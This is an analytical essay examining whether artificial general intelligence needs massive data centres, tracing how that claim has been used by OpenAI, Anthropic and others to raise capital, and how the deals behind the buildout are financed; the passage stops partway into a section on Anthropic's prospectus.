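# Does artificial general intelligence require massive infrastructure? How the claim is used to obtain capital, energy and data, and how it can be tested

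## What exactly is said to be necessary, and for what?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several large AI companies say they aim to build it. They and their backers argue that nobody can build it, or that these companies cannot build it first, without data centres, electricity and data on a very large scale. They make this argument when asking investors, utilities and governments for money, electricity and political support. This is a necessity claim, a claim that a goal cannot be reached without a given resource, usually in a given amount by a given date.

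Builders are the companies that develop the models and those that finance and equip them. They hold that more computing power brings better models, and that revenue from those models will pay for the next round of computing power. OpenAI's finance chief Friar (2026) makes this argument in *The Work Now Within Reach*. Critics such as the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, reply that presenting AGI as always about to arrive mainly keeps investment flowing into infrastructure that the dominant companies want. Efficiency researchers, who study how better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result, expect the requirement to fall and doubt that today's requests reflect a fixed need.

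Part of this disagreement is about facts. A good deal of it, though, comes from people using "AGI", "compute" and "need" in different senses.

### A goal with several definitions

The AI Now Institute traces the term AGI to 1997, when it was used in contrast to "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow fields. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was among those that revived the term in the 2010s. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans".

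These are different targets. A system could do most office work and still fail at things any child can do. Read literally, "most economically valuable work" also includes much nursing, building and cooking, which software alone cannot do. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the charter's wording contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and social choices determine which work counts as valuable. She also criticised the other wording because it doesn't specify which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, or with what tools.

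When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI explained that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". Their partnership included an unusual term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Willison (2026) traces the history of this term in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. For some years, therefore, money depended on what counted as AGI, and someone had to be able to tell when it had arrived.

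In December 2024 the news site The Information reported how the two companies had settled this in an unpublished 2023 agreement. AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in all. The test was the ability to generate the profit, which left room for judgement, so the common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion in profit" is not quite right. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Even so, a profit threshold is a strange part of a definition of intelligence, because a narrow product with enough customers could meet it.

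The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025 so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies. Its end removes the best-known case in which two parties had a financial reason to agree on what AGI is.

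A little over four months later OpenAI released a model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he agreed with Altman's description, but that the term is less meaningless to a company that needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising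 funds.

Altman says people at OpenAI now talk more about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The company's documents also mention AGI less, with twelve uses in the charter and only two in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published eight years later in a largely different tone. Microsoft has adopted the newer term too, launching a "humanist superintelligence" team in November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks as Microsoft Unveils ‘Humanist AI’*. Altman still used the older term in June 2026, when he listed a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth among OpenAI's three big goals, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

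### Training, research, inference and gigawatts

"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power that goes into developing or running AI. It covers several activities with quite different needs.

A model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time so that the model's output matches its data more closely or scores higher under a scoring procedure. The computation that does this is called a training run. GPT-6 Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs (chips that carry out many calculations in parallel) at a site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

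Research compute includes the final run and the trial runs, abandoned ideas and tests that come before it. The compute used for this earlier work can grow even if the final run does not. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. A company pays for a training run once per model, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model, and Friar puts OpenAI's audience at more than one billion people a week. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, which favours putting them close together with very fast links, but a company can spread inference over many separate sites. A data centre that answers ChatGPT requests may be a sensible investment, but that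 would not show that AGI requires it.

Companies usually add all this up in gigawatts, or billions of watts, which measure the rate at which a site can draw electricity. OpenAI writes of "scaling gigawatts of new datacenter capacity" with Microsoft, and in a separate deal it planned to buy 2 gigawatts' worth of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The unit is convenient because chips differ so much between makers and generations that a count of them means little, while a site's power supply limits how many of any kind it can run. As a rough guide, if one GPU with its share of cooling and networking draws 2 kilowatts, then 100,000 of them draw 200 megawatts, or a fifth of a gigawatt. The planned Trainium purchase is ten times that.

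Gigawatts measure power, and the amount of computation they support depends on the chips. Friar reports that OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much peak output per watt as the commercial systems in the same tests. On those figures, one gigawatt of the new chips could do the work of 1.5 gigawatts or more of the others. So a claim that some goal needs 5 gigawatts is incomplete if it leaves out which chips would be used.

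### Four claims that sound alike

People who argue for large data centres make at least four different claims, often within the same speech.

The weakest version of the claim is that more compute helps. People usually support it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. Even the AI Now Institute describes the present generation of AI as the product of scaling up data and computing power.

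A second claim is that compute is sufficient, so that scaling present methods will lead to AGI. In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed nearly 500 researchers, and 76 percent thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute cites this result against the companies' claims. It is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the survey came a year and a half before Astra, but mainly because it concerns whether scaling is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still believe that AGI will require every planned data centre as well as a new idea.

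That belief would be the third claim, that AGI is impossible without compute on this scale. A single team could refute it by reaching AGI with far less, but a company that reached AGI with a great deal would not have proved it, since a method that needs less compute might exist. Whether the claim is true also depends on the date, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same performance from less compute, can make an amount that was necessary one year excessive a few years later.

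The fourth claim is that a particular firm or country needs the compute to reach AGI first. This can be true even if the third claim is false. If AGI took only 1 gigawatt, a company with 5 might still reach it sooner, because it could try more ideas at once. But the amount needed to be first depends on what rivals have, and has no natural upper limit. If every competitor halved its capacity, their order might not change.

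In OpenAI's safety proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models that September came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An agreement among competitors could relieve any pressure to build that comes from competition, but it could not change how much computation AGI itself takes.

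The first of the four claims has by far the most evidence. Listeners who do not distinguish between the claims will tend to treat that evidence as support for the other three.

### The five parts of a necessity claim

A testable necessity claim has five parts: the goal, the amount of the resource, the deadline, who will own the resource, and who will pay for it. Ownership and payment are included because, even if AGI needs 10 gigawatts, it takes a separate argument to show that a particular company should own that capacity or that electricity customers should help pay for it. Speakers frequently leave that argument out.

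In his principles of April 2026, Altman writes that for prosperity to be "fully realized and widely shared", governments may need to consider new economic models and "we need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure" while developing technology to bring its cost down.

| Part | What Altman wrote | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prosperity, "fully realized and widely shared" | A way to tell when it has happened |
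| Amount | "huge amounts" | A figure in gigawatts, chips or dollars |
| Deadline | Nothing | A date |
| Owner | "we" | Whether "we" is OpenAI, the industry or society |
| Payer | Nothing | Any named source of the money |

The goal in that sentence is not AGI. The "we" is also ambiguous. It stands next to "our governments", which suggests society at large, but in the next paragraph Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", where the buyer can only be OpenAI. If revenue is small relative to the purchases, most of the money must come from sources other than current customers, which Altman does not name.

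OpenAI's contracts contain numbers, but its goals usually appear in other documents. The statement of principles offers universal prosperity without quantifying the infrastructure needed. OpenAI's plan to buy 2 gigawatts of Trainium does give a quantity, and the supplier said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI in return, but Directions on Microsoft describes the purpose as "certain workloads". Older statements also give goals without quantities. In its charter, OpenAI foresees a need for "substantial resources", and its 2019 announcement mentions "a lot of capital".

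A complete claim would sound more ordinary. A company might say that it needs a 3-gigawatt site to train a model that passes a certain test by the end of 2028, and that it will lease the site and bondholders will finance it. An outsider could then ask whether anyone had passed the test with less, or was on course to.

### Why an undefined goal protects the claim

Suppose a small laboratory matches a leading model with a tenth of the compute. A developer pursuing AGI can accept the result and still claim that AGI requires massive infrastructure, because the leading model was never AGI. Nothing in the definition of AGI rules out this reply.

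OpenAI can ask for more capacity whether or not Astra marks the arrival of AGI, as Brockman says it may. If it does, the capacity OpenAI already had, including its research compute, was enough, and nobody needs another data centre to reach AGI. New ones might still be worth having to serve customers or to pursue superintelligence, but those goals need separate arguments. If it doesn't, AGI remains in the future and the company can go on saying that reaching it requires more capacity.

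A vague claim can still be true, and builders may well be right that the next large advance will take much more hardware. But evidence can't support a claim that no result could count against, so an investor or a regulator has to judge it on trust. The AI Now Institute complains, with reason, that unclear definitions and timescales make the case for AGI hard to contest.

The same vagueness weakens the other side. Johnson declines to call Astra AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. By that reasoning, nobody can show that AGI is far off or that it will be cheap. Efficiency researchers can show that a particular test score takes less compute than it did a year ago, but they can't show that AGI does.

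Altman and Brockman have suggested measuring superintelligence by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed it as a basis for safety limits, not as a justification for data centres, and, as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should lie. But if a company named a target score on a fixed body of text, outsiders could estimate how much compute is needed to reach it and track whether that amount falls.

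## Where did the claim that AGI needs vast computing power come from?

The best-known argument for computing power in AI is Rich Sutton's short web essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), concluded from a review of 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation beat, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. In chess and Go, for example, researchers spent years trying to write down what good players know, but programs that relied on large-scale search and learning overtook these efforts.

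People who favour very large data centres often cite Sutton's essay, but its argument depends on computation getting cheaper. The ultimate reason he gives is Moore's law, the long-running exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Researchers who wait a few years get far more computation for the same money, so they should choose methods that can use it. This doesn't imply that anyone has to spend a thousand times as much money today.

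OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period. Most of the growth must therefore have come from developers paying for more chips, running them for longer and choosing hardware better suited to the work.

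OpenAI's analysis recorded how much computing power developers had used, not how much they had needed. The growth it found also slowed. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* reports less than one doubling in the computing power used for the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, when the earlier rate would have produced about ten. OpenAI's figure implied more than elevenfold growth a year. Other researchers, using data from 2012 to 2022, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, which is still more than fourfold growth a year.

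### What OpenAI's founders told one another

OpenAI's founders discussed the cost of computing well before that measurement appeared. Many of their emails are public because Elon Musk, an early donor, later sued the company. Some came out as court exhibits. OpenAI released others in its own defence, so its selection is not neutral.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them in an email to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" (OpenAI, 2024). He was comparing the figure with Google's and Facebook's spending, and his email contains no estimate of what AGI would cost. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an exhibit listed by Tech Emails,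 an online archive.

That same month Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas. Sutskever wrote that massive clusters of computers were well worth having, but that "they play a less important role".

By June 2017 Sutskever put much more weight on hardware. He explained why in an email that month, which OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. A large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at the same time. Sutskever thought this was a small advantage, which is why a university laboratory could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, so a large cluster could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI, which was training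 a program to play the video game Dota 2, needed ten times as many GPUs within two months.

A month later, in a July email, Sutskever turned this into an argument about AGI. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. He argued that hardware speed therefore limits which ideas a laboratory can discover, just as a particle accelerator that is too small leaves some questions out of reach however clever the physicists are. He said OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy, and increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. Even so, he believed that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

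This is the third claim of the previous section, that AGI is impossible without a great deal of compute, with an amount attached. Sutskever made it privately, years before OpenAI had a product to sell, which suggests that he believed it. But one of the recipients was OpenAI's main donor, and the email goes on to call funding the biggest thing outside the founders' control. Its forecasts also deserve some suspicion, since Sutskever expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, and robotics to be "completely solved" within three. The email doesn't show how he arrived at the $10 billion ceiling, but he would presumably have set it higher if he had expected hardware to improve more slowly.

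The same email calls for "an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is about beating rivals, and Musk's emails are almost entirely about that. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was headed for certain failure relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, suspected that compute would be necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI, and proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla to pay for it. Musk agreed. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

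In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that its founders had realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. But in the emails it released, the 2017 figure is a total of less than $10 billion, and billions a year are first mentioned in Musk's message of December 2018. Musk said OpenAI needed that money to stay relevant alongside Google and its laboratory DeepMind, and did not say it was needed to reach AGI.

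### A company designed to buy computing power

In March 2019, two days before Sutton's essay appeared, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit and gave compute as a main reason. OpenAI wrote that, in its experience, the most impressive results came from combining new algorithms with the largest amounts of computing. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no legal structure that suited both its mission and its need for capital. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

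OpenAI's claim that it needed billions supported forming a for-profit company only if donors would not give that much. Brockman reported in January 2018 that potential backers had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. OpenAI's independence also raised its costs. Fortune (2019) pointed out in July 2019 that many of OpenAI's corporate rivals belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time. Microsoft, which owns such a business, invested $1 billion in OpenAI that month. In October, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called that sum petty cash compared with what OpenAI needed.

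In a more critical account, the AI Now Institute (2024) argues that profit was a consideration from the beginning, and that OpenAI later put its business together hastily, partly to cover growing compute costs. On this view, the promise of AGI helps attract the investment that pays for the computers. The emails fit both accounts, since the founders discussed ownership stakes and GPUs in the same months.

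### What the trial added

In 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and for three weeks OpenAI's founders had to explain under oath why they had changed its structure.

Altman testified that only a for-profit could raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The Mendocino Voice reported that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but the work needed hundreds of millions and then billions. Sutskever, who had since left the company, testified that a computer on the scale of the human brain would cost "a lot of dollars". Donations had met with "reasonable success", and the consensus was to become a for-profit, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam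 Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Brockman said OpenAI's computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is a more than 1,600-fold increase in nine years, and the 2026 figure alone is five times Sutskever's ceiling for the whole project. But the two years are hardly comparable, because the $50 billion includes the cost of serving users, and OpenAI had no ChatGPT to run in 2017.

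Musk's lawyers challenged Brockman's motives. Brockman acknowledged a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, and the evidence included a 2017 diary entry in which he asked what would "take me to $1B", according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). This affects how far to trust his account of the restructuring, but it is little help in judging the hardware claim, because someone who wants to be rich can still be right about how many GPUs a model needs.

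The two sides were fighting over who should control the money and what the founders had promised, and neither had much reason to dispute that AGI takes enormous computing power. Musk had said so in 2018 and had a competing AI business by the time of the trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk told the court Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015. He also testified that a for-profit arm would have been acceptable if its profits were limited and it ceased to exist once somebody had "figured out" AGI.

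The verdict didn't settle the question of need either. After two hours the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

### From laboratory budget to national project

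By 2024 Altman was making the case for computing power to a much wider audience. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's chip-making capacity, which might cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Fortune (2024) reported that in May he told students at Stanford it did not matter whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, because "we're making AGI". OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is also $50 billion, although revenue now covers part of it.

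Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, published that September, gave governments a different reason to care about infrastructure. Without enough of it, Altman warned, AI would become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. This argument is about how many people can use AI once it exists, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that developers need the same infrastructure to reach AGI.

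Stargate, announced at the White House in January 2025, combined these purposes. It was a joint venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which planned to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. The announcement promised American leadership in AI and hundreds of thousands of jobs, and said the partners looked forward to developing AGI. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to some 30 gigawatts of capacity, while its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year (Fortune, 2025). Altman said the commitments ran over about eight years. They include a large part of Stargate, so the two totals overlap.

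### What the changing number can tell us

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | $1 billion in pledges | To look credible beside Google and Facebook | The public and possible recruits |
| February 2016 | $20 million a year for three years | OpenAI's financial needs | Musk, as a donor |
| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion of hardware in total | Building AGI | Musk and Brockman, privately |
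| December 2018 | Billions of dollars a year | Staying relevant to Google and DeepMind | OpenAI's founders, from Musk |
| March 2019 | Billions over the coming years | Cloud computing, staff and supercomputers | The public and investors |
| February 2024 | $5 trillion to $7 trillion, as reported | Worldwide chip-making capacity | Investors and governments |
| January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | American data centres for OpenAI | The US government and the public |
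| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion over about eight years | 30 gigawatts of capacity | Investors and the public |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion through 2030, as reported | OpenAI's total compute spending | Not public; from an unnamed source |

The amounts in the second column pay for different things over different periods, so they are not evidence that the price of AGI keeps changing. Only the July 2017 figure is an estimate of the total cost of building AGI, and it is neither updated nor withdrawn in the later documents in the table.

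Sutskever's estimate has held up better than the growth in spending suggests. If each of the roughly 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra cost $50,000 installed (an illustrative figure), the hardware cost about $5 billion, half of his upper limit. This comparison leaves out research compute and every earlier model, and people disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Still, the larger sums in the table don't by themselves show that his estimate was too low.

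Two of the changes look like retreats. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that Altman had scaled the chip plan down from trillions of dollars to hundreds of billions. If trillions had been the minimum needed for AGI, the smaller plan should have meant giving up on AGI, but OpenAI kept that goal. The original figure was probably an ambition or an opening bid. Because it came from press reports and not from a published plan, it is poor evidence of what OpenAI believed AGI required.

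The second apparent retreat is the target of roughly $600 billion in compute spending through 2030. *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (The Standard, 2026) attributes the figure to a source who spoke to Reuters in February 2026. If spending is spread evenly, the target is $120 billion a year over the five years from 2026, about a third less than the $175 billion a year implied by $1.4 trillion over eight years. The total falls by more than half because the new target also covers fewer years.

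Even that may overstate the cut. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and a total of $600 billion by the end of 2030, its annual spending must grow by about 45 percent a year. Three more years of that growth would bring the eight-year total to about $2 trillion, well above the original commitment. The figures may also cover different spending, since commitments to build capacity can include money that partners spend on buildings and chips. The reported target could therefore reflect a smaller plan, a slower one or only a different way of counting.

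A company can have good reasons to revise such a plan. Chips may improve, there may be fewer customers than expected, or lenders may ask for better terms. A change made for any of these reasons would show that the first number was a business plan, which depends on prices, demand and technical need, but not that it was dishonest. A utility or government that heard the number presented as the minimum for AGI would have reason to ask which of the three had changed.

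### Doing more with less

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the opposite pitch. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was joint lead author of OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, so the company was hardly sceptical about scale when it began. In January 2026 its president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic aimed to "do more with less" and had kept up with the frontier using a fraction of its competitors' compute and capital.

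"Less" was relative, since Anthropic already had about $100 billion in compute commitments at the time, several times what Sutskever had thought AGI would cost in total. In April 2026 it announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years.

Anthropic's record is evidence against the claim that a frontier developer must match the spending of its largest competitor. It gives much less support to the idea that a small budget is enough, because Anthropic advertised its efficiency but later signed contracts for gigawatts of computing capacity. Those contracts don't establish what AGI needs, since Anthropic also had a fast-growing number of customers to serve.

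## How does the expectation of AGI raise money?

A company that orders gigawatts of computing capacity before its customers can pay for it has to raise the money from others, who decide whether to supply it based on what they believe about the future. Sociologists were studying how such beliefs spread and change an industry decades before the current wave of data centre construction.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

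Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described the basic process in 1993. Researchers or firms promise that a technology will do something valuable. Once enough people accept the promise, it becomes a requirement. Those who made it must show progress, and their rivals decide that they can't stay out. This brings in money and staff, which the firms use to produce results, or at least visible activity. The original promise then looks more credible, so the next round can be larger.

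This line of work became known as the sociology of expectations, and Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed it in 2006. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), their main idea is that promising a technology helps create the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to arrive.

This can happen whether or not the promise is true. Moore's law began as a forecast, but chip makers treated it as a schedule and spent what it took to keep up. A mistaken promise can attract money for years, until somebody checks the results against it. That check is unusually hard for AGI because the term has no agreed definition.

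Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim study sociotechnical imaginaries, which they define as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". An expectation is a particular claim, such as that a bigger cluster of chips will produce a better model, whereas an imaginary is a picture of a whole future society in which such claims seem natural. Jasanoff and Kim developed the idea by comparing countries and later extended it to companies. An investor who shares the picture assumes AGI will come and asks only who will own it, which is a much easier question for a company seeking money to answer.

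### Two chief executives, four rhetorical moves

Barkett used both bodies of theory to compare Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Both essays appeared in the autumn of 2024. Altman's runs to about 1,000 words, while Amodei spends about 10,000 imagining the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. The comparison used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions support the writer's position. Barkett analysed each essay separately, then looked for features they shared despite their differences in length and tone.

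The two writers make four of the same rhetorical moves. They say they are not prophets but still make prophecies. They present AGI as the next stage in a long human story, so that its arrival seems both inevitable and good. They concede serious risks but remain optimistic. Finally, they put companies like their own at the centre of the future without describing them as businesses with something to sell. This last move is the most relevant to fundraising, because a reader who accepts it can see buying shares in such a company as helping to steer something that is coming anyway.

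Competitors have good reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the position both companies occupy. Two essays are limited evidence for this, and Amodei had worked at OpenAI for years, which makes the similarity less surprising. The study also has no comparison from outside AI. If the head of a fusion company would make the same four moves, they are evidence of how founders write and have little to do with AGI in particular.

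Barkett acknowledges a more important limit, which is that the method can identify what a text does but can't establish whether it persuades readers. A text can raise money only if it does. Barkett also discusses a simpler reading, in which talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of benefits to humanity keeps regulators friendly. Barkett calls this reading incomplete, though not wrong, because such essays also help give their authors the authority to speak for the future. The simpler reading may be enough to explain where the money comes from.

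### From the shareholder to the lender

The money comes first from shareholders. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, and it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. On 18 November it priced its public offering at $83 a share and offered about 956 million of its own shares (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later it announced that the banks managing the sale had bought another 147 million. Together those shares raised about $91.6 billion before fees.

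Some of this money pays for computing directly. The rest helps convince suppliers that Anthropic can honour a ten-year compute commitment, which is an agreement to buy or lease capacity in future years. The buyer often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a cloud company or data centre developer has such a commitment, it can start to build.

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The estimate is based on a typical 200-megawatt site, where the chips and other computing equipment cost about $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion.

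The largest cloud companies could once pay such bills out of their own income. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital investments in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

The companies therefore turn to outside financing, including leases, private credit and special-purpose vehicles. Under a lease, a developer owns the data centre and the cloud company pays rent. Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks. A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up to own one project and borrow against it, which can keep the debt off the balance sheet of the company that uses the building.

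Meta's Hyperion data centre is financed through a special-purpose vehicle with $27 billion of debt on about $30 billion of assets, according to Xu's *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh. Meta leases the site for four years at a time. At the end of each term it can renew, or leave and pay a guarantee that covers part of any loss in the site's value. The owners' equity is only about $3 billion, so the lenders would start to lose money if the assets lost more than a tenth of their value and the guarantee did not make up the difference.

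Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2032. Together with early work on later projects, that would cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. This would be a larger share of the economy than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms took. Van Nieuwerburgh is forecasting what companies will build, not estimating what AGI needs. If GPT-6 Astra's training run drew roughly 0.2 gigawatts, 183 gigawatts could power about 900 runs of that size at once.

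Beliefs about AGI matter most to the shareholders in this chain. If a company builds AGI and profits enormously, its shareholders get the profit, but a lender gets only the agreed interest. Someone who lends against a data centre therefore needs to believe only that the tenant will pay rent until the loan is repaid. AGI still affects that lender indirectly, because the tenant can pay its rent with money raised by selling shares on the promise of AGI. If shareholders lose faith, the tenant might then be unable to pay, and even lenders with no opinion about AGI could lose money.

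Van Nieuwerburgh worries that nobody can easily see how large those losses might be. These arrangements spread the risk among project owners, funds and banks without removing it, and they hide some of the obligations. In the podcast interview, he said it was still too early to call this a threat to the financial system as a whole.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some companies in this chain both sell to AI developers and invest in them. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. A letter of intent is not a binding purchase, though. Amazon's deal with Anthropic is a better example because Anthropic had to disclose the terms when it went public.

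*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes those terms. Under an April 2026 agreement, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. It will provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion installments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and, with some exceptions, must pay any shortfall.

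Even if Amazon invests the full $20 billion and Anthropic returns every dollar, Anthropic has to find another $90 billion from customers, shareholders or lenders to meet the $110 billion minimum. Critics often say that such deals send the same money round in a circle, but that would be true of less than a fifth of this one. Amazon's money matters more than its share suggests because it could cover the early payments. Spread evenly over ten years, the minimum is $11 billion a year, so $20 billion would cover almost all of the first two years, when Anthropic is least able to pay for itself.

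Amazon gets a customer committed for a decade, which makes new data centres easier to justify. It also owns shares that gain value when other investors become more hopeful about Anthropic. Amazon would lose both the customer and the value of its shares if Anthropic failed, so its investment is some evidence that it expects Anthropic to pay. The investment is poor evidence that AGI needs the computing power, because Amazon earns money from selling it whether or not AGI does.

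Other suppliers have made similar arrangements. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and may provide up to $20 billion more. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and also offers it credit to pay the rent. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Broadcom's potential financing at $42 billion. Shortly before the public offering, Parekh reported that companies in the AI chip supply chain planned to invest $26 billion alongside ordinary investors. Parekh had noted in September that Nvidia had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which were competing for computing power.

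### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Investors can sue a company over misleading statements in its prospectus, so the prospectus is a better guide than a chief executive's essay to what the company is willing to defend. The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk their lawyers can think of.

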